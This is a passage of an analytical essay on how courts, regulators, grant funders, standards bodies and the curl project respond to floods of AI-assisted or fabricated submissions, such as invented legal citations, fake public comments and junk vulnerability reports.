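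Liu and colleagues tested whether software could catch errors in legal briefs by planting them in extracts from federal appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021. They also added a set of AI-written statements about cases. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, caught the following shares of the errors.

| Error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
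| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| The filing misrepresents what a real case decided | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent also found more than ten genuine typing errors that the original lawyers had missed. However, the agent's detection rates are shares of known errors, so they don't measure false alarms. In the full data set, 1,107 of 4,499 citations were false, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a far higher proportion than a court would see. As with AI-text detectors, flags are less reliable where violations are rare. Suppose one citation in 500 were false, and a checker caught every fake but wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound citations. Only about one flag in six would be right, so a clerk would have to confirm each one.

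The four questions also affect what a court may do with a confirmed flag. A conference can reject the paper, but a court could tell the filer which citations it could not find and allow a few days to correct them before a judge reads the filing. This would take few resources and would separate careless filers from those who stand by invented citations. Such screening is still mostly a proposal, though vendors are selling it. eCourtDate's *AI Detection for Courts* advertises a service that sends every flag to a person.

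Another proposal, from National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, is that parties attach a copy of each case they cite, so that the electronic filing system can compare the copies with the list of citations. Lawyers download the cases anyway. But the lawyers in *Mata* had copies of fake cases that ChatGPT had written, so the system would also need to compare each copy with an independent source.

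Such a source isn't always free. Many American opinions are behind paywalls on Westlaw and Lexis, and free ones often lack the official page numbers, which is why the agent did so badly on them. In Canada, the non-profit database CanLII offers most decisions free, so a judge can fairly expect anyone to look a case up, although CanLII doesn't let software agents search it. An American court that punishes people for not checking cases should give them a free way to do it. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that provides free tools for looking up cases.

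### Caps and fees

Courts cannot adopt arXiv's limit of two submissions a month, because a person with three genuine grievances has a right to bring three cases. The nearest equivalent is an order requiring a vexatious litigant, someone with a record of groundless lawsuits, to get a judge's permission before filing another. A judge makes such an order against one person, based on that person's record and after hearing their objections.

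These orders can do little about the recent growth. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4 percent of the complaints probably written with AI's help came from people who had not appeared in the sample before. Even if every repeat filer were vexatious, the orders would reach only about a fifth of such complaints. ICLR's quota applies to newcomers, the group that a court is least entitled to restrict.

Judges have more freedom to limit filings within a case. Federal appeals courts already limit a main brief, normally to 13,000 words. A judge who receives a tenth motion from the same party can require that party to get permission before filing another. Docket entries per case have risen by more than a third, so these limits may save more time than any limit on new lawsuits.

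Courts also charge fees, but these have not stopped the growth in cases filed without lawyers. Starting a federal civil case costs 405 dollars, about four times IJCAI's charge for an extra paper, and people who declare under penalty of perjury that they can't afford it may ask for a waiver. Waivers became less common among plaintiffs without lawyers after ChatGPT's release, falling from 42.3 to 35.9 percent of cases. These rates, applied to Cohen-Sasson's quarterly totals, imply that roughly three-quarters of the additional plaintiffs had no waiver. Someone who hopes to recover 20,000 dollars has reason to pay the fee if the chance of success is above 2 percent. A much higher fee would deter more people, but it would fall hardest on those who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

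### Where courts were ahead of publishers

Courts were fining people for fabricated citations almost three years before arXiv announced its one-year suspension. They could move quickly because the signature rule already existed and an identifiable person had signed.

Courts also publish their decisions on sanctions. A lawyer can read how much others paid and why, and Charlotin can compile the cases in a database, whereas arXiv and ICLR have not said how many authors or papers they penalised for fabricated references. The courts have no official total either, and an opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting*, asks Congress to require one from the federal courts' administrative office.

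Courts can make offenders compensate the people who checked their citations. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon case, a party's lawyers had to cover $8,044.25 of the other side's fees. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Reviewers and librarians who prove that references don't exist receive no such compensation.

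Finally, a penalty in one court can follow a lawyer to others. On 3 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about his use of AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026) explains that the immigration courts then suspended him for the same six months. arXiv's critics predicted that authors it suspends will post elsewhere, and publishers have no comparable arrangement to prevent this. They could build one using ORCID numbers, but only if the first venue had heard the author's side and explained its decision well enough for the others to rely on it.

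## Which lessons apply to regulators, grant funders and standards bodies?

Regulators, grant funders and standards bodies fall between courts and conferences, and the four questions that separated those two have different answers for each.

| Question | Regulator taking public comments | Grant funder | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it refuse to look? | No, if the comment arrives in time | Yes, under rules it announces | It can ignore a draft, but not a serious objection |
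| Must it give reasons? | Yes, and a court can overturn the rule | Usually, to the applicant | Yes, to participants, who can appeal |
| Does the submitter have something to lose? | Almost nothing | This grant and future ones | A reputation, if they have one |
| Can somebody check the error cheaply? | Often who sent it, seldom whether it is right | Seldom, since a proposal has no results yet | Often, by testing the claim |

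### Why a regulator can't cap comments

A US federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal and let anyone comment on it, mostly through Regulations.gov. It must then consider the comments and explain its decision, and people whom the rule harms can sue. At a panel covered in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Lauren McFerran, who runs a technology institute for the AFL-CIO union federation, said judges look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and the final rule.

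Legally, the points that comments raise matter more than the number of people who raise them. If one engineer shows that the agency assumed half the real price of a filter, the agency may have to redo its estimates. A million copies of a letter of support give it only one argument to consider. If the agency adopted a limit like arXiv's two papers a month, it might not read the correction because it was the engineer's third comment, and a court could send the rule back for that reason.

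A cap would also miss the worst abuse, because the people behind fake comments usually put a different name on each one. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2017 to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, it received 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 8.5 million came from a campaign by the largest broadband companies and that one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million.

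The broadband campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters. According to Fortune (2021), the firms instead copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had agreed to join. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, so the companies had not broken New York law, but she reached agreements with three of the marketing firms. The opening of her report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, describes a comment submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

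All of this happened five years before ChatGPT. The firms needed lists of real people, and simple software could do the rest.

### Were the recent campaigns written by AI?

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired a company called CiviClick to produce the emails. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

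The original Los Angeles Times investigation, republished as GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found it unclear what AI had done in this campaign. CiviClick advertises an AI-powered platform, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies having used AI for it. People often cite this as an AI campaign, and the California legislator who wrote a bill on the subject described the emails as AI-generated, but both claims go further than the evidence.

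Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4 percent, which is not absurd. But one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names.

Staff wrote to 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent the emails. Of the five who answered, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were typical, the true share of disowned emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. To estimate it within 10 points, the agency would need about 100 answers, which at the same response rate would mean contacting some 3,400 people. An association of local governments and its allies nevertheless told California legislators that "many" people had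 disowned their emails.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board also faced other pressure against the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments that opposed them, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge. The margin was two votes, so nobody can say which of these was decisive.

Other cases leave the same doubt. Takemura reports that ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area denied sending comments against air rules that were submitted in their names. The firm that ran that campaign advertises its use of AI, but the group behind it says the campaign used none, according to Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. The proven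 offence in these cases is using people's names without permission, as in 2017.

The clearest example of AI in public comment is Objector, a British service described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the state bill. Objector scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches. A couple in Kent designed it after spending hundreds of hours fighting a planning application near their home. Its customers use their own names and have real objections, which the planning authority has to weigh. Such a service could add more to officials' work than any fraud, even though nobody would have done anything punishable.

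### Confirming, grouping and summarising

Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This is the wrong practice to copy from publishing, because an agency has to deal with a sound argument whoever or whatever wrote it. The NeurIPS chairs could reject a position paper because AI wrote it, since they wanted to publish human arguments. Generative AI may also help people comment on a rule for the first time, as the White House (2024) pointed out.

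Agencies have better reason to check whether the named person agreed to the comment. Regulations.gov uses reCAPTCHA, a test to keep out automated programs, but someone pasting in a stolen name can pass it as easily as anyone else. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill that would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment, has the same weakness. An agency could email a link to the named person and record the comment as theirs only after they click it. It should send the email at once, while the sender is expecting it, since hardly anyone replied when the South Coast staff contacted them months later.

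A fraudster could still create free email accounts, as dishonest authors do to impersonate reviewers, but a list of stolen names would no longer be enough. An agency can still consider the arguments in unconfirmed comments without treating them as evidence of what the named people think. This would also protect people who want to stay anonymous, which some laws allow. California's open-meetings law for local government, for example, lets people comment under an alias.

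Grouping duplicate comments reduces the reading. The White House reported that one agency used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At five minutes each, reading time would fall from 25,000 hours to 2,500. The House bill would let agencies post one sample of a mass comment and state how many copies arrived. It would not change their duty to consider the comments.

AI weakens this measure because a campaign can now give each supporter a differently worded letter. Text-matching software would count every letter as distinct, and the agency would again need 25,000 hours. To avoid that, it would need software that groups comments by argument, which is harder to check because two letters can reach the same conclusion from different facts.

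Agencies already use AI for this kind of sorting. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Stephen Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told the panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand, so some automation is a clear improvement. But because rulemaking is not a vote, a tally of support and opposition is the least useful thing to extract from the comments.

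The more serious mistake is to miss a new point. Suppose that 200 of 30,000 distinct comments each raise one, and that the software files 5 percent of those as routine. Officials would never see ten new points, and each could give an opponent grounds to sue. If officials read a random 300 of the routine comments, they would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the ten. An agency should therefore set the software to pass along anything doubtful, because reading an extra comment takes five minutes and missing a new point could lead a court to strike down the rule.

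Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned the panel that officials could also misuse AI deliberately, by having it ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. An agency could guard against this by publishing the instructions it gives the AI for sorting comments and keeping the originals, so that a court could see how it chose which comments to read.

California's SB 1159, which became law on 30 September 2026, excludes AI systems from the legal definition of the "persons" who may request records and take part in public meetings, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The committee's analysts had noted in June that no agency treated AI as a person, so they could not tell what the change would do. They proposed amendments that would let people use AI to take part at a volume "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person",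 without setting a numerical limit. Another amendment would make it unlawful to use AI to pretend that a real person had contacted an agency. That is closer to the actual offence, but it would not cover anyone who did the same thing with a mailing list and ordinary software, as the firms did in 2017.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials would have to question people about how they had written their comments. The bill let agencies use the checking tools that AI developers must provide under another California law. The committee described those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they might expose a fake speaker on a video call but would not help check an email.

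The best publishing measure for a regulator to copy is therefore to ask each named person to confirm their involvement, as journals could do to guard against unauthorised co-authorship. The worst is the submission cap, which would restrict the few people with many valid points without stopping forgers.

### Six grant applications a year

Grant funders have more freedom to refuse applications. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, accepts at most six per calendar year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. The limit began with applications due on 25 September 2025. It covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*.

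NIH (2025) explained that some investigators had submitted large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI, and that this could unfairly strain its reviewers. It acknowledged that relatively few people averaged more than six a year, but it had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications.

The cap's effect on reviewers depends on how many investigators used to exceed it and by how much. If 50 investigators had each sent 40 applications, the cap would have removed 1,700. If 500 had each sent eight, it would have removed 1,000. NIH could measure the effect by comparing the number and scores of applications from these investigators with those from everyone else. A fall in the total would prove little by itself, since the number of applications also depends on the money available.

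The cap should still work better for NIH than for arXiv. Universities normally submit applications for their researchers, so an applicant can't open a second account. Members of a group can get around arXiv's limit by taking turns to post, but a colleague who lends a name to a grant application may become legally responsible for running the project. Few people could lead more than six new projects at once, whereas a productive scientist may well finish three papers in a month.

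The limit has drawbacks. Resubmissions count toward it, so a researcher with three good ideas that each need a second attempt within the year would use all six applications. A joint application counts toward both leaders' limits, so a junior researcher could be unable to submit one because a senior partner had already sent six.

NIH has a second rule, which is much harder to enforce. It does not accept an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed it or any of its sections, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*, a notice to researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. UCSF also requires its investigators to certify that their applications comply, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. NIH uses detection software to help find violations, and its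 sanctions include withholding future awards and terminating a grant, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance.

NIH's rule is about who came up with the ideas, but a detector only estimates whether a chatbot wrote the sentences. An applicant who rewrites a chatbot's idea in their own words can pass, while one who used a chatbot to tidy the English of an original plan may be flagged. Pangram flagged many human-written abstracts that a chatbot had polished. With careers at stake, NIH would do better to question flagged applicants about their plans, as the journal TMLR did with authors it had doubts about. If applicants can't explain why they chose their experiments, that is a concern whatever the detector's result.

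Some funders also draw lots, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does when its panels can't separate applications of similar quality. This spares reviewers from arguing over tiny differences, but it makes a cap on applications more necessary, because every extra application adds another chance of winning. If one application in ten wins the draw, someone with six in it has a 47 percent chance of at least one grant, and someone with 40 has a 99 percent chance.

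Funders can also require applicants to review each other's proposals, as the US National Science Foundation tried in 2013. If each application needs three reviews and applicants must supply as many, someone who submits six applications must write 18 reviews, which takes 90 hours at five hours each. This restores some of the effort that used to limit submissions, and it does not favour rich laboratories as a fee would. But applicants compete for the same money, so they have a reason to mark each other down. ICML also found that some people who are required to review hand the job to a chatbot. A funder would need to send proposals to people competing in a different pool and check the reviews.

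Funders should be warier of using AI to make the decisions, since even the best model in the *TASTE* test was not much better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers preferred. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT to say in under 120 characters whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities counted as diversity programmes. The exchange came to light in a lawsuit over the cancelled grants, according to GovExec. A funder may have to defend a cancellation in court, and an answer that short contains little reasoning to support it.

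The cap is thus the publishing measure that fits funders best, and rejection on a detector's evidence fits them worst.

### How a standard gets written

Standards bodies write the technical specifications that let products from different makers work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is responsible for many of the internet's basic protocols, is the most open of the large ones. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a proposal that expires after six months unless someone updates it. Working groups take up some of these drafts and discuss them on public mailing lists. A chair decides, without a formal vote, when a group has reached "rough consensus", which means it has properly considered the objections but hasn't necessarily satisfied everyone who made them. The finished documents are called RFCs.

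The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, draws most of the people in its groups from member organisations, but it also publishes drafts for outside comment and expects the groups to respond. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, which comment and vote on drafts. Individuals normally take part through a national committee.

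The IETF is the most exposed to text generated in bulk, and ISO the least. Someone with a chatbot can't send 500 comments directly to ISO, though a national body could pass them on. The same person can join an IETF mailing list in minutes. If 300 people each spend two minutes reading a message to the list, it takes up ten hours of expert time. Drafts do less harm, because a group can let a bad one expire. Objections are harder to ignore, because a chair who overlooks a valid one may face an appeal.

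IETF participants have begun to complain about AI-written contributions. In a February 2026 thread, *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* (2026), Bob Hinden supported requiring authors to disclose when AI tools had written a draft, but probably not an email. John Levine expected the people whose drafts suffered most from AI to lie about using it. Cheng Li (2026), an engineer at Huawei, backed disclosure and disliked having to read AI-written documents that no human had checked. Another participant worried that people who prompt a chatbot can't know whether the text infringes someone's copyright, and Levine (2026) agreed. Standards bodies need permission to publish what people contribute, so they have a reason for disclosure rules that journals only partly share.

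The proposals are at an early stage. A May draft posted by the IETF (2026) suggests rules for authorship of RFCs and for disclosing AI use in preparing them. *LLM Email Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), an IETF draft from August, covers emails, slides and chat messages, and mainly recommends that the organisation develop guidelines.

This is thin evidence of overload. The complaint thread shows that some experienced participants are irritated, but not how many AI-written messages arrive or whether they delay any standard. A software project that also depends on a few experts and accepts reports from strangers is a better guide to what may be coming.

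### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its developers estimate that it runs in up to 30 billion places. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and a small team has to work out whether the flaw is real. The project used to pay a bounty of 500 to 10,000 dollars for genuine ones.

In 2025, vulnerability reports written with chatbots began to overwhelm the curl team. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one report of a supposedly serious new attack, attributed to a function that did not exist in curl and supported by a faked test record. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said at a conference that about one report in six used to identify a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did.

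Stenberg had tried several of the measures that publishers use. A form that asked reporters to declare AI use worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could return the next day under a new account. Shaming people in public helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. It also moved its reports to another website, which proved to be a mistake. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to the old site, still without rewards.

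Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk had gone by April. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities was back at 15 or 16 percent, but reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI. Where the team had received 100 reports with about four real vulnerabilities, it now received 200 with about 31. The number of reports that did not describe vulnerabilities also rose, from 96 to 169, although more of these identified ordinary bugs.

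Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were gambling on a payout. It can't explain all of the improvement, because AI tools were getting better quickly in the same months and other projects saw the same change. In February, early figures had led Stenberg to think that ending the bounty might not make much difference. The workload rose anyway. In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg said his wife had become worried about his working hours (quoted in Willison, 2026).

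The project then accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a pause Stenberg describes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). One person emailed him a report anyway, which he ignored. The developers rested and caught up with other work, no emergency occurred, and he heard no complaints. But he expected a backlog of reports when the project reopened, so the pause may not have reduced the team's work.

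From 26 October the project required reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and kept only the serious ones private. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years had fallen below the serious level. In a post on the same blog page as *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg accepts that attackers get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws and that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share the work. The project can't dismiss minor flaws, because the system that catalogues vulnerabilities allows appeals, and someone else would then register them.

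That last constraint is the closest parallel to a standards body's situation, since it can't dismiss a valid objection either. The curl case also suggests that a working group that now receives nonsense could soon receive many correct but trivial objections, such as one about an odd combination of settings that no product will ever use. Disclosure would not help then, since the objections would be valid whoever found them. It hardly helped curl even against the nonsense, which fits Levine's prediction.

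Questioning authors directly, as TMLR did, is the publishing measure that suits a standards body best. Its participants already work together for months, so a chair can ask someone to explain a draft at a meeting or to show the fault in working code. Stenberg similarly asks reporters for a short explanation in their own words, a program that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a fix. Such requests move effort back to the person seeking attention, and a newcomer with a sound point can meet them without knowing anybody. A strict cap on messages fits worst, because a chair could not honestly declare that a group had dealt with every objection if the cap had stopped someone from raising one.
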